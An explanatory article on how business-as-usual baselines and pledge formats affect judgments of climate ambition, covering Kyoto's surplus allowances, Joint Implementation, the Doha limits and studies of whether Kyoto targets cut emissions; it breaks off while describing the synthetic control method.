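# Business-as-usual baselines for measuring the ambition of emissions pledges

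## What does it mean for a pledge to go beyond business as usual?

A business-as-usual (BAU) baseline is an estimate of the greenhouse gases a country would emit if its government made no new effort to limit them. Governments use these baselines to state their climate pledges, and analysts use them to judge how demanding the pledges are. Past emissions alone are not enough to judge this, because a country with a fast-growing economy may have to work hard just to hold its emissions steady, while emissions in a country whose heavy industry is closing may fall by a third without any climate policy. The second country's government could promise a large cut and fully meet it without changing anything.

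Whether a pledge goes beyond business as usual (BAU) depends on what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so analysts choose an emissions path, called the baseline, to represent it. They disagree about which path to choose, and much of the disagreement is over how to treat policies that a government has already adopted. Some BAU projections leave out all climate policy. Others include existing policies, which brings them close to a current-policies projection, meaning the emissions expected if adopted policies continue and no new ones are added. A 20% cut below BAU is more ambitious when the projection already includes existing policies. A baseline is different from a base year, which is a past year, such as 1990, whose recorded emissions serve as the reference for a target.

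### From negotiated limits to self-written pledges

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 after bargaining over emissions limits. Each industrialised country accepted a limit set as a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. Developing countries took on no limits. In countries where industry had collapsed after 1990, such as Russia and Ukraine, the limits were far above actual emissions, so those countries had surplus allowances.

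Unlike Kyoto, which it succeeded, the Paris Agreement of 2015 leaves each country to decide what contribution is feasible and fair. As ISIpedia, an online encyclopedia of climate impacts, explains, governments agreed on a common temperature goal, well below 2°C of warming and preferably 1.5°C, instead of dividing the world's remaining emissions among countries. Dividing them would have required agreement on how much weight to give to historical responsibility, level of development, population and gross domestic product (GDP). Each country sets out its decision in a nationally determined contribution (NDC).

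Every party submits a new NDC every five years. Each one is to be a "progression" that reflects the party's "highest possible ambition", wording repeated in the *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) from the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). Neither phrase refers to what emissions would have been without the pledge, so a government can show progression by promising more than it did last time. By 27 March 2026, more than 130 of the 194 parties with earlier NDCs had submitted a new one, and most of these set targets for 2035, according to the International Energy Agency in *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026). The United States is no longer a party, since its withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

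Governments also left the format of the pledges open. ISIpedia interprets this as one of the concessions made to get every country to join. The open format makes the pledges harder to add up.

### One target, many formats

Take an invented country. In 2015, its base year, it emitted 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (a unit that expresses all greenhouse gases by the warming effect of carbon dioxide). Its BAU projection for 2035, which leaves out even the climate policies it already has, is 140. With those policies in place and no others, the projection is 120. The government pledges to emit no more than 125 in 2035. It could write that pledge in any of these ways:

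| Format | The target of 125, as the government might write it | What a reader needs to get back to 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute level | 125 million tonnes in 2035 | Nothing further |
| Change from a base year | 25% above 2015 | Recorded emissions in 2015 (100) |
| Cut from BAU, existing policies left out | About 11% below BAU in 2035 | The BAU projection (140) |
| Emissions per unit of GDP | 37.5% below 2015, per unit of GDP | Growth of GDP from 2015 to 2035 (here it doubles) |
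| Peak year | Emissions peak by 2030, then fall about 4% by 2035 | The height of the peak (here 130) |

The base-year format is nearly as clear as the absolute one, because historical emissions are fairly well known. With the BAU format, the reader has to trust a forecast. If the forecast rises, the country may emit more without changing the percentage in its pledge.

Emission intensity is emissions per unit of GDP. In 2015 the country emitted 100 million tonnes with GDP indexed at 100, an intensity of 1. Its pledge to cut intensity by 37.5% by 2035 lowers this to 0.625, which allows 125 million tonnes if GDP doubles to 200. If GDP grows by only 60%, the pledge allows 100 million tonnes. If GDP grows by 140%, it allows 150 million, more than the original BAU projection. Under current policies, the country would emit 120 million tonnes at a GDP of 200, a 40% cut in intensity, so the pledge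 requires less than the country would do with no new policy.

A pledge to peak emissions by a given year doesn't limit how high the peak can be unless the government also sets a level. A country that promises to peak by 2030 would keep its promise whether its emissions peaked that year at 130 or 160. China has now also committed to bringing its emissions 7–10% below their peak by 2035, but outsiders still need to know the height of the peak to convert that percentage into tonnes. The World Resources Institute, a research organisation, expects that China could do better than this target on current trends.

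These formats are all in wide use. The secretariat's *Nationally determined contributions under the Paris Agreement* (2024) covers the 168 NDCs in force in September 2024, which represent 195 parties (the European Union and its 27 member states share one). About 37% of parties promised a cut from a base year, and 46% promised either a cut from BAU or a lower emission intensity. Only 4% named a peak year or period, and 2% added a carbon budget, which is a total for several years. About half listed strategies and actions, often next to a numerical target, so the shares overlap. The secretariat's synthesis of the first progress reports under the agreement, *Biennial transparency reports and national inventory reports* (2025), has a separate category for targets that are not about emissions, such as more renewable energy or more forest. An analyst must model how these targets affect emissions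 before comparing them with any baseline.

Even a numerical pledge can be hard to convert into tonnes. The Bahamas' 2016 NDC, according to ISIpedia, promises a 30% cut from BAU by 2030 on one page and a 30% cut from 2010 levels on another. For our invented country, the same inconsistency would leave a choice between 98 million tonnes (30% below the BAU figure of 140) and 70 million (30% below the base-year figure of 100). ISIpedia used the BAU version. When a government gives a BAU percentage but no BAU figure, ISIpedia takes the missing projection from a standard "middle-of-the-road" scenario of population, economic growth and emissions, which researchers have scaled down to single countries, so the result is partly its own estimate. However, in the NDCs that ISIpedia examined up to the end of 2020, more than 90 countries that used some other format also supplied the absolute figure or the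 numbers needed to calculate it.

Pledges also differ in what they cover. Some include only carbon dioxide, or only certain sectors such as energy, so the analyst must guess the emissions left out. Many governments split their pledge into an unconditional target, which they promise to meet alone, and a conditional one, which depends on outside support. Suppose the invented country offers to cut its emissions to 110 if richer countries help to pay. That would be about 8% below its current-policies projection, whereas its unconditional target of 125 is about 4% above it. The UNFCCC secretariat estimated in 2024 that global emissions in 2030 would be 0.8% higher than in 2019 if countries met only their unconditional targets, and 5.9% lower if they also met their conditional ones.

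The target of 125 million tonnes is therefore 25% above base-year emissions, about 11% below BAU without existing policies, and about 4% above projected emissions under current policies. All three figures are correct, and a government that wanted to look ambitious would publish the 11%. Yet if it adopts no further policy, the country will emit 5 million tonnes less than its pledge allows. Analysts call this overachievement, and they call the unused room under such a target hot air.

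None of these comparisons shows whether the target is enough, which depends on how far emissions must fall to limit warming. Suppose that a path consistent with 1.5°C of warming would bring the invented country down to 70 million tonnes by 2035. Its target is then 55 million tonnes too high, however it compares with any forecast. The UNFCCC secretariat cites an estimate by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that global emissions must fall by about 60% (range 49–77%) between 2019 and 2035 to hold warming to 1.5°C, but how much of that cut each country owes is disputed. If the government pledged 100, it would have to cut 20 below current policies, a real effort, but would still miss the benchmark by 30. A country whose emissions were heading for 65 without any climate policy could pledge 70 and match the benchmark without making any effort.

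### Compliance and depth

Political scientists had met the same problem in other kinds of treaties. In the early 1990s some scholars of international law and politics concluded that states generally keep their treaties with little threat of punishment. Critics called them the managerial school because they saw a breach as something to manage. In their view, states seldom break treaties on purpose, and breaches usually come from vague wording, a lack of administrative capacity, or social and economic changes that governments cannot control. They recommended better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state is doing. They considered punishment costly and political, and thought it fell mostly on weak countries. Chayes and Chayes (1993), lawyers and leading members of the school, wrote in *On compliance* that the general level of compliance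 is "inherently unverifiable by empirical procedures", and they treated the belief that states usually comply as a starting assumption.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance was high but reject the conclusion the managerial school drew from it. They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75%, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and counts the mistakes. She finds few in either district and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras that rehearse less may play easier pieces, such as Haydn instead of Mahler, so a count of mistakes means little without allowing for the difficulty of the music.

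States choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years on an agreement they expect to break. Existing treaties are therefore disproportionately ones that states find easy to keep. A high rate of compliance is equally consistent with states honouring any agreement without enforcement and with states signing only agreements that need none. Telling these apart requires a measure of difficulty, which Downs and colleagues call depth.

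Ideally, they write, depth would be the share of the benefits of perfect cooperation that a treaty captures. Since nobody knows what perfect cooperation would look like, they settle for something more practical: how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. For pollution, that is the reduction the treaty requires relative to an estimate of pollution in its absence. Applied to a climate pledge:

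**depth = counterfactual emissions − pledged emissions**

The pledged level goes into the formula, and what the country later emits does not, because the pledged level is the figure against which others judge compliance. For the counterfactual, where no trustworthy theoretical estimate exists, the three suggest two stand-ins. One is the status quo when the states sign. The other is a prediction from the yearly rate of change before that. Suppose the invented country signed in 2025, when it emitted 115, and that its emissions had risen by 1.5 a year since 2015. The earlier trend would take it to 130 in 2035. With the two projections from before, there are four candidates:

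| What stands for the counterfactual | Emissions | Depth of a pledge of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| BAU, existing policies left out | 140 | 15 |
| Earlier trend, continued to 2035 | 130 | 5 |
| Current-policies projection | 120 | −5 |
| Status quo at signing | 115 | −10 |

A negative depth means the pledge allows emissions above the counterfactual. It is hard to judge which row is most credible, and analysts disagree.

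Compliance, by contrast, depends on whether a country's emissions stay within its pledge. Suppose a country is projected to emit 120 under current policies. If it pledges 125, adopts no new policies and emits 120, it complies. If it instead pledges 90 and emits 95, it fails to comply, even though its emissions are 25 below the projection. Ranking governments by compliance alone would therefore favor the first outcome.

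Downs and colleagues use a model of two states to explain why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Each state starts with a tariff of 100%, and they agree on equal cuts. Each gains if both cut, and gains more if it cheats while the other complies. As the agreed cut gets larger, the benefit of the treaty grows, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. The only deterrent is the threat that both will return to high tariffs for a time. In their worked example, a 5% cut needs a threatened punishment of two periods, and even a threat to retaliate forever cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37%. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the general lesson is that a shallow agreement can survive with hardly any enforcement, so its survival is not evidence that a deep one could survive the same way.

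Downs and colleagues then look for shallow treaties and find them in arms control. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of long-range missile launchers when the Americans were building none, and it let the Soviets finish those under construction. The follow-up treaty of 1979 required fewer launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%, much in line with what both sides were planning. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is a more surprising example because many people count it as the great success of environmental diplomacy. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states had ratified it, and Downs and colleagues cite economists who concluded that polluters had been ready to make those cuts voluntarily.

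This evidence has limits, some of which they concede. They grant that cooperation may work differently in arms control than in trade or the environment, though they think the fields differ less on this point than one might hope. They also accept that some deep treaties do without enforcement, and that a shallow treaty can be worthwhile, since a small departure from the counterfactual may bring large benefits. They object to drawing conclusions about hard agreements from easy ones.

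They also admit that either stand-in for the counterfactual is "obviously quite crude". In fields where there is little to gain from cooperation, the measure makes a treaty look shallower than it is. The measure is least reliable when the country itself changes. The nuclear and conventional arms treaties from the end of the Cold War, one of which cuts the warheads it covers by about 40%, look deep because they are compared with a forecast of what the Soviet Union would have built, and the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. They remark that nobody would judge the depth of the NATO alliance by comparing Germany's behaviour during the war with its behaviour afterwards. A year after they published, negotiators at Kyoto agreed emission limits for Russia and Ukraine with a base year of 1990, when both were still Soviet republics.

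## How did the Kyoto Protocol create surplus allowances, and what became of them?

Every industrialised country that accepted a Kyoto limit received a stock of allowances for the five years from 2008 to 2012. Each allowance, called an assigned amount unit (AAU), let the country emit one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. A short formula set the number:

**assigned amount = base-year emissions × target percentage × 5**

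A government that had promised an 8% cut had a target percentage of 92%. After the five years, it had to hand in one unit for every tonne the country had emitted. If it ran short, it could buy AAUs from another government, or credits from projects that cut emissions abroad. It could sell or save any units left over.

Russia had promised only to keep its emissions at the base-year level, so its target percentage was 100%. The final accounts for Russia from UNFCCC (2016) put base-year emissions at 3.323 billion tonnes, which gives an assigned amount of 16.62 billion over five years. Russia emitted 11.19 billion tonnes in that time, which left 5.43 billion units, a third of what it had received and enough to cover nearly two and a half more years of its emissions.

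Even the base year and its recorded emissions could be revised. An earlier UNFCCC review put Russia's assigned amount at 16.08 billion tonnes. After reviewers visited the country, the figure rose to 16.62 billion, so Russia gained 535 million units with no change in its target. Russia also moved its base year for three groups of industrial gases from 1990 to 1995. The formula for assigned amounts multiplies base-year emissions by five, so any correction to them counts five times.

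The surplus came from the collapse of Soviet industry. Grubb, in *The Kyoto-Marrakech System*, reports that industrial carbon dioxide emissions fell by 39% in Russia and 48% in Ukraine between 1990 and 1998. Most of the fall came before the 1997 Kyoto conference. Paltsev (2000), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, puts the drop in carbon emissions across Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union at 34% by that year. Grubb reports that economic recovery mostly brought greater efficiency and emissions stayed roughly flat, whereas most economists had expected them to rise again.

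Some Eastern European governments gained more room to emit by choosing a base year earlier than 1990. Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania picked years in the 1980s when their emissions were 15–17% higher than in 1990. Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor (2001) calculated in *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations* that this turned the region's combined target from a 7% cut below 1990 into a 3.3% rise above it. Poland promised to cut emissions to 6% below 1988, but they were already about 20% below 1988 when it made the promise, according to *Will Doha Burst the Hot Air bubble?* (2012) by the campaign alliance Climate Action Network.

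A surplus counts as hot air only if the country did nothing to earn it, and the evidence of that is fairly clear here. Den Elzen, Roelfsema and Slingerland (2009), in *Too hot to handle?*, a report for the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL), concluded that the former Soviet bloc countries would easily meet their targets without any specific policy to cut emissions. If Russia's recorded emissions are taken as the counterfactual, the depth of its target, in Downs and colleagues' sense, was minus 5.43 billion tonnes. If Russia did make some effort, its counterfactual emissions were higher than recorded, and its target was a little less shallow.

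### What forecasters expected

Victor and colleagues estimated the surplus in advance, using six scenarios of future energy use from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis and the World Energy Council. Scenarios A1, A2, A3 and B are BAU projections that include existing climate policies but no new ones. C1 and C2 add a carbon tax that rises steadily. For each scenario, they compared projected emissions from fossil fuels in 2008–2012 with the 1990 limit. Their results were in tonnes of carbon, which are converted to carbon dioxide in the table (one tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide).

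| Scenario | Main assumptions | Combined surplus of Russia and Ukraine, 2008–2012 (million tonnes of CO2) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | High growth, plentiful oil and gas | 480 |
| A2 | High growth, heavy use of coal | 40 |
| A3 | High growth, cheap renewable and nuclear power | 1,720 |
| B | Moderate growth, the "middle course" | 4,100 |
| C1 | Carbon tax, nuclear power gradually replaced | 2,480 |
| C2 | Carbon tax, new kinds of nuclear reactor | 2,580 |

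All six scenarios produce a surplus, including the three with high growth. In A2 it is only about 1% of the middle estimate, and Victor and colleagues thought Russia and Ukraine might use it up and leave the treaty as early as 2011. The surplus is largest in scenario B, rather than in the two "green" scenarios, because B has the slowest economic recovery in the former Soviet Union. The size of the surplus depended more on the recession than on climate policy.

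Even scenario B underestimated the surplus. It gives Russia alone 3.2 billion tonnes from fossil fuels. Those fuels produced about 79% of Russia's greenhouse gases in 1990, so if the other gases fell at the same rate, the surplus for all gases would be about 4.1 billion tonnes, compared with 5.43 billion in the final accounts. Other researchers had warned that counting the other gases could shrink the former Soviet surplus by nearly 60%. Victor and colleagues doubted this, and the outcome supports them. They left out forests because estimates ranged from Russia's forests absorbing a lot of carbon to being a net source. Over five years, that uncertainty was about as large as their highest estimate of the surplus.

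They were less successful at predicting what governments would do. In scenario B the surplus was worth between $22 billion and $170 billion, depending on the permit price, while Russia's gas exports had earned about $10 billion in 1997. The researchers doubted that governments would ratify a treaty with such a windfall. They also expected Russia and Ukraine to sell quickly, since governments were due to renegotiate the targets every five years and a country with surplus units could expect a tighter limit. But the treaty came into force in 2005, and Russia had sold no AAUs by early 2012, according to Aldrich and Koerner's *Unveiling Assigned Amount Unit (AAU) Trades* (2012).

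### Few buyers

The United States, the biggest likely buyer of surplus allowances, left in 2001, when the Bush administration rejected the protocol. By Grubb's figures, the United States emitted about 1.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide more than its yearly Kyoto allowance in 2000, compared with about 260 million for the European Union and about 150 million for Canada. Grubb collected models of the allowance market that economists had run with and without the United States. In four of them, the price of a tonne of carbon dioxide fell from between 15 and 52 dollars to between 5 and 14 without the United States. In a fifth, it fell close to zero. Prices were also pushed down when forecasters lowered their emissions projections for Russia and Ukraine, and when governments meeting in Marrakesh in 2001 agreed to let countries count some of the carbon that their managed forests absorb.

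Grubb argued that real prices would not follow these models, in which every government buys the cheapest units on offer. Russia and Ukraine could earn more by holding units back. Buyers could trace each unit's origin by its identifier and refuse units that looked like payment for nothing. Much of this happened. The EU did not let companies use AAUs in its emissions trading scheme. Aldrich and Koerner cite a count of about 190 million units sold by September 2010, when estimates of the total surplus ranged from 8 to 13 billion.

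Sellers and buyers usually kept their prices secret, but a few became public. In late 2008 Slovakia sold 15 million AAUs to a newly created company, Interblue, for €5.05 each, when an EU allowance cost €15–20. Interblue resold them for €8 or more. Ukraine later cancelled two deals with private firms, totaling 150 million units, because of worries about resale and secrecy. According to Climate Action Network, the price of an AAU fell from €13 in 2008 to below €0.50 by 2012. The group argued that pledges for the years after 2012 were too weak for anyone to need the surplus.

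Some sellers tried to make their units more acceptable through green investment schemes, which spent the proceeds on projects that cut emissions. Russia had helped to shape the idea at Marrakesh. Aldrich and Koerner distinguish "hard" schemes, which aim for measurable reductions and sometimes for one tonne per unit sold, from "soft" ones, which fund useful activities such as energy-efficiency programmes without matching them to units. Estonia used hard schemes to improve district heating and public transport. A successful hard scheme would turn a unit of hot air into a real reduction after the sale. The protocol did not require sellers to have a scheme, and Poland, Slovakia and Lithuania sold units before they had finished setting theirs up. Japan said it would buy only units backed by such schemes, but outsiders could not check what its money had paid for because the public log of transfers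 records only which countries traded.

### How surplus allowances became credits

Another route was Joint Implementation (JI), under which a project that cut emissions in one country with a Kyoto limit earned credits that a government or company elsewhere could use. The host country had to cancel one of its own AAUs for each credit it issued. Suppose a steelworks earns credits for a million tonnes by installing equipment it would have bought anyway, and the buyer of the credits emits a million tonnes more. If the host country has no AAUs to spare, it must cut a million tonnes somewhere else, and global emissions stay the same. If it has billions to spare, it can cancel a million without making further cuts, and global emissions rise by a million tonnes.

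Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) tested how often this happened in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, a study for the Stockholm Environment Institute. They drew a random sample of 60 projects and judged whether each could plausibly claim that it would not have gone ahead without the credits. The evidence included the developers' investment calculations, the obstacles they claimed to face, and whether they had considered credits before they started. The researchers also examined in detail the six largest types of project, which included putting out fires in coal waste heaps and capturing gas that oil companies would otherwise burn off. Only one type, the removal of nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants, was sound overall.

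By March 2015 host countries had issued almost 872 million credits. The researchers judged that about three-quarters probably did not represent extra reductions, and found that about 95% came from countries with a large AAU surplus. Multiplying the three figures gives roughly 620 million tonnes, close to their estimate that JI may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes. *Credit scheme backfired, hiking greenhouse gases, study finds* (2015), a news report, identifies Russia and Ukraine as the main offenders.

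The figure of 600 million depends on what project owners and credit buyers would have done without JI. The researchers had to infer the owners' choices largely from documents that developers wrote to win approval. For the buyers, the study compares actual emissions with a world in which countries met their targets at home. A government that would otherwise have bought surplus AAUs would have emitted just as much without JI, so JI made no difference in its case. Companies in the EU's trading scheme did not have that alternative, since they could use JI credits but not AAUs.

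The credits may also have given some owners a reason to pollute more. A chemical plant that earns credits for destroying a waste gas gains by producing more of the gas, as long as its baseline rises too. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examined how the chance to earn extra credits may have affected the amount of waste gas at Russian plants. This weakness is separate from the surplus, because here the baseline responds to the reward.

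### Carry-over and the Doha limits

The protocol let governments carry unused AAUs forward without limit. Before the 2008–2012 period ended, Den Elzen and colleagues forecast a surplus of 13 billion: 7.2 billion in Russia, 3.1 billion in Ukraine and Belarus, and 2.8 billion in Central Europe. Their figure for Russia was a third too high because they assumed higher base-year emissions, and lower emissions during that period, than those in the final accounts.

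*Empty targets?* (2019), by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, counted 14.1 billion unused AAUs, about a quarter of the 57.6 billion that governments had received. It lists 5.1 billion in Russia and 4.0 billion in Ukraine. The Ukrainian figure looks too high. Ukraine's 1990 emissions were about 920 million tonnes, so its assigned amount for the five years was about 4.6 billion, and at its 2005 rate it would have emitted more than 2 billion over that period. Ukraine had probably not yet handed in units for its own emissions. If so, the true total surplus was between 12 and 13 billion.

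Around the time of the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, den Elzen and colleagues calculated how carrying over surplus allowances would affect the next round of targets (journal version 2010). Industrialised countries had offered to cut emissions to 11–19% below 1990 levels by 2020. Spread evenly over ten years, the old surplus would cover about 6% of those countries' 1990 emissions each year, so they could meet their targets with real cuts of only 5–13%. Russia and Ukraine had also offered new targets above their projected emissions without climate policy, which would create about 4 billion more surplus units by 2020. That figure could pass 10 billion if the new limits started from the Kyoto level instead of actual 2010 emissions.

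They then used an economic model to compare five ways of handling the surplus. The two extremes were letting Russia, Ukraine and Belarus save and sell all of it, and cancelling it all. The other three were compromises they had discussed with negotiators, mainly from the Dutch delegation. The results assume that countries meet the upper end of their 2020 offers, except under stricter targets.

| What governments do with the surplus | Cut in industrialised countries' emissions, 1990–2020 | Carbon price (US dollars per tonne of CO2) | Net revenue of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus in 2020 (billion dollars) |
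|---|---|---|---|
| Allow full saving and sale | 13% | 5 | 11 |
| Cancel it all | 21% | 24 | 12 |
| Set stricter targets for all, to absorb it | 25% | 25 | 25 |
| Set a stricter target for the surplus countries, with a reserve they cannot sell | 22% | 24 | 12 |
| Cancel the old surplus, allow sale of the new ("optimal banking") | 19% | 15 | 19 |

Russia and its neighbours would earn almost the same whether they sold all their surplus units or lost them all. Selling everything would drive the price down to 5 dollars, while without the surplus they could still sell credits from projects and forests at 24 dollars. Optimal banking would earn them considerably more than either extreme, and den Elzen and colleagues thought it the easiest compromise to agree on, although it cuts emissions least of the three. Stricter targets would cut emissions most, but they would cost the other industrialised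 countries 69 billion dollars, and the researchers saw no political will for them. They advised using cancellation only as a bargaining threat, since Russia might leave the treaty if it were carried out.

These results rest on a model in which the three former Soviet countries act as a single seller trying to earn as much as possible. Den Elzen and colleagues say this is unrealistic. Russia had shown little interest in selling, and the worldwide carbon market in the model did not exist. The price estimates are therefore less reliable than the surplus estimates, although the size of the surplus also depended on their assumptions about the recession and the starting point.

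In 2012, the Doha Amendment extended Kyoto to 2020 and limited the use of surplus units. According to Carbon Market Watch, a country could use its own saved AAUs, but could buy other countries' saved units only up to 2% of its own original assigned amount. To limit new surpluses, the amendment also barred countries from receiving more units for 2013–2020 than they would need to keep their emissions at a recent average. In the terms of Downs and colleagues, negotiators were now using something close to the status quo as the counterfactual, rather than a distant base year. Even so, Carbon Market Watch expected a further surplus of about 1.7 billion units, mostly in the EU.

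The amendment came into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. Russia took on no target for that period, so it had no new limit to count its saved units against. The amendment placed the old units in a reserve and left open whether governments could use them after 2020. In 2019 most governments held that AAUs had no value outside Kyoto, but Australia had signalled that it would count its surplus towards its Paris pledge.

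### The case for the surplus

Den Elzen and colleagues report that Russia regarded its units as a rightful and strategic asset. One argument for this view is that the effect on the atmosphere depends on how much gas is emitted, whatever the reason. Russia's emissions fell by more than those of any country that cut on purpose, and Russians endured a long depression as they fell. Aldrich and Koerner also describe the argument that a country in recession should not have to pay for deeper cuts. They add that an economist could see the market as working as intended. Governments had agreed a collective limit that already took the high Eastern European emissions into account, and trading let them meet it cheaply.

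This argument holds as long as the surplus stays unused. If Russia emits less and nobody emits more in return, the atmosphere benefits whatever the cause. A sale, however, lets another country emit more. Using 2008 figures, Aldrich and Koerner estimated that Canada would exceed its limit by about a billion tonnes. If Canada had bought a billion units of Russia's surplus, both countries would have complied, and neither would have emitted a tonne less than without the treaty. The collective limit doesn't rescue the argument, because Grubb found that the industrialised countries' combined emissions were already below it by about 1998. Their combined target was ambitious only against forecasts of growth, and in the former Soviet bloc that growth did not happen.

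A stronger defence is that generous limits persuaded countries to take part. Kyoto could take effect only once industrialised countries that produced at least 55% of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. Russia accounted for 17.4% and the United States for 36.1%, so once the United States had left, the others could not reach 55% without Russia. Aldrich and Koerner, drawing on earlier research, write that Russia ratified because of the 1990 base year, and that Russian officials and foreign negotiators knew it would bring a surplus. Den Elzen and colleagues give a different reason: the EU had promised to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Both may have mattered, so it is hard to say how much of the surplus was needed to persuade Russia to ratify.

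The right to sell was also part of the bargain. In 1999 the EU proposed a ceiling on how many units a country could buy or sell. In October 2000, while the United States was still taking part, Paltsev found that a ceiling would give Russia and Ukraine a reason not to ratify, but that Russia could not credibly threaten to leave on its own. A year later Russia's ratification was indispensable, and the agreement governments reached at Marrakesh contained no ceiling.

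The surplus did much less harm to the atmosphere than its size suggests. The roughly 600 million tonnes that passed through JI equal about 5% of the surplus, and most of the rest was still in government accounts in 2019. This was partly luck, since it depended on the United States leaving, Russia holding back and buyers not wanting the units. Russia's target required no cuts, so the benefit of bringing Russia in depends on whether the treaty changed emissions in the countries whose limits did constrain them.

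## Did the Kyoto targets change emissions?

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) examined the final accounts for 2008–2012 and found that all 36 countries that took part in full had complied. Nine of them emitted more than their limits: Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Their combined excess was about 1% of the emissions that the protocol capped, and they covered it with units and credits from abroad.

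Together, the countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their limits allowed. Shishlov and colleagues put hot air, the surplus left by the collapse of Soviet industry, at 2.2 billion tonnes a year. The rules for counting carbon in forests and soils lowered the group's net emissions by another 0.4 billion. If the United States and Canada had taken part, the margin would have been 1 billion smaller. Adjusting for any one of these factors would still have left the group under its limit. But without the hot air, and with the United States and Canada included, the group would have exceeded its limit by about 0.8 billion tonnes a year.

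The recession that began in 2008 helped too. *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?* (Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso, 2015) reports that industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions had fallen by about 7% by 2009 and attributes a substantial part of the fall to the crisis. Withdrawals also improved the record. Canada was heading for a large breach, but it left the protocol and dropped out of the count. It did so a few weeks before the last date on which leaving would have made a difference, according to Climate Home News' *Why it's wrong to label the Kyoto Protocol a disaster*.

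Official claims of success usually compare emissions with the base year. UNFCCC's *Emission Reductions under the Kyoto Protocol Pave the Way for Increased Ambition* (2024) reports that the average emissions of countries in the second period, 2013–2020, were 22% below 1990. Economists have used three main methods to estimate how much of such a fall the treaty caused.

### Comparing changes

The simplest method compares countries that had targets with countries that did not. Suppose that over a decade emissions rise from 100 to 103 in countries with targets and from 100 to 110 in countries without. If emissions in the countries with targets would otherwise have risen by 10, the targets lowered them by 7. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It gives the wrong answer when the two groups were already on different trends before the treaty. If emissions had long been growing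 by 3 a decade in the countries with targets and by 10 in the others, the calculation would still give 7, even though the targets had no effect.

Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso applied the method to 170 countries from 1992 to 2009, controlling for population, income, lasting differences between countries, and events that affect every country in the same year. Countries that had ratified with a target emitted about 19% less than the others, but this compares industrialised countries with the whole developing world. They therefore estimated the probability that each country would take on a target, based on growth in GDP, population and emissions, and paired each country that had a target with the most similar country that had none. The gap shrank to about 10%, and to about 7% when they weighted the observations by those probabilities. They consider the 7% figure the most reliable. Emissions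 per unit of GDP were about 9% lower in countries with targets, which suggests to them that the targets worked by making production cleaner.

One of Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso's charts casts doubt on this. Among high-income countries, the average emissions of those with and without targets moved together until the early 1990s and then diverged. They take the earlier similarity as support for their method. But most countries with targets ratified between 2002 and 2005, so ratification cannot have started a divergence that began about ten years earlier. Their list of countries with targets also wrongly includes South Korea, which had none, and omits Poland, which had one.

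### Using an unrelated decision

Governments chose whether to ratify, and those that expected to meet their targets easily had more reason to do so. Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso found that countries with slower growth in GDP and emissions were more likely to take on a target. Because of this self-selection, targets would correlate with low emissions even if they had no effect.

One way around the problem is to use an instrumental variable, something that makes a country more likely to accept a target but has no other connection with its emissions. Economists use it to predict which countries will accept targets, then test whether emissions are lower in those countries, instead of in the countries that actually accepted targets. The prediction leaves out any private reasons a government had for expecting low emissions.

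*Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) estimated that Kyoto targets lowered domestic emissions by about 7%. It compared four-year averages from before and after ratification in 40 countries, 12 of which had no target, and used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict whether a country had a target. A companion paper, *What a Difference Kyoto Made* (2011), argues that both the court and the protocol raised fears about national sovereignty, so a government that was comfortable with one tended to accept the other.

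Aichele and Felbermayr also examined whether emissions had moved abroad. A country that closes a steelworks and imports its steel reduces its domestic emissions, but the world's emissions may not change. They combined trade flows with emissions per unit of output in each industry of the exporting country, and used input-output tables, which record what industries buy from each other, to add the emissions of suppliers. This gave each country's carbon footprint, the emissions caused by what it consumes and invests, wherever they occur. Targets did not lower footprints, and the ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. They concluded that the protocol had at best no effect on world emissions.

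These results depend on whether court membership is a valid instrument. The governments that joined the court may also have been the ones most inclined to adopt climate policies, with or without Kyoto, in which case the 7% would include the effect of that inclination. Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso also tried using court membership, World Trade Organization membership and the number of foreign carbon-credit projects a country had financed together as instruments. Their estimates rose to 25–30%, but the instruments failed a standard validity test. When they kept only high-income countries, the estimate fell to 11%.

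### Building a twin

The synthetic control method makes a separate counterfactual for each country. Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, used it on 15 Western countries that together produced about half of the 1990 emissions covered by targets. It works in four steps:

1. Collect a pool of places that had no target.
2. Give each place a weight, so that the weighted average matches the country's emissions, income, growth and other traits as closely as possible in the years before the treaty.
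3. Carry the weighted average forward. This "twin" stands for what the country would have emitted without a target.
4. Subtract:

**estimated effect = the country's emissions − its twin's emissions**

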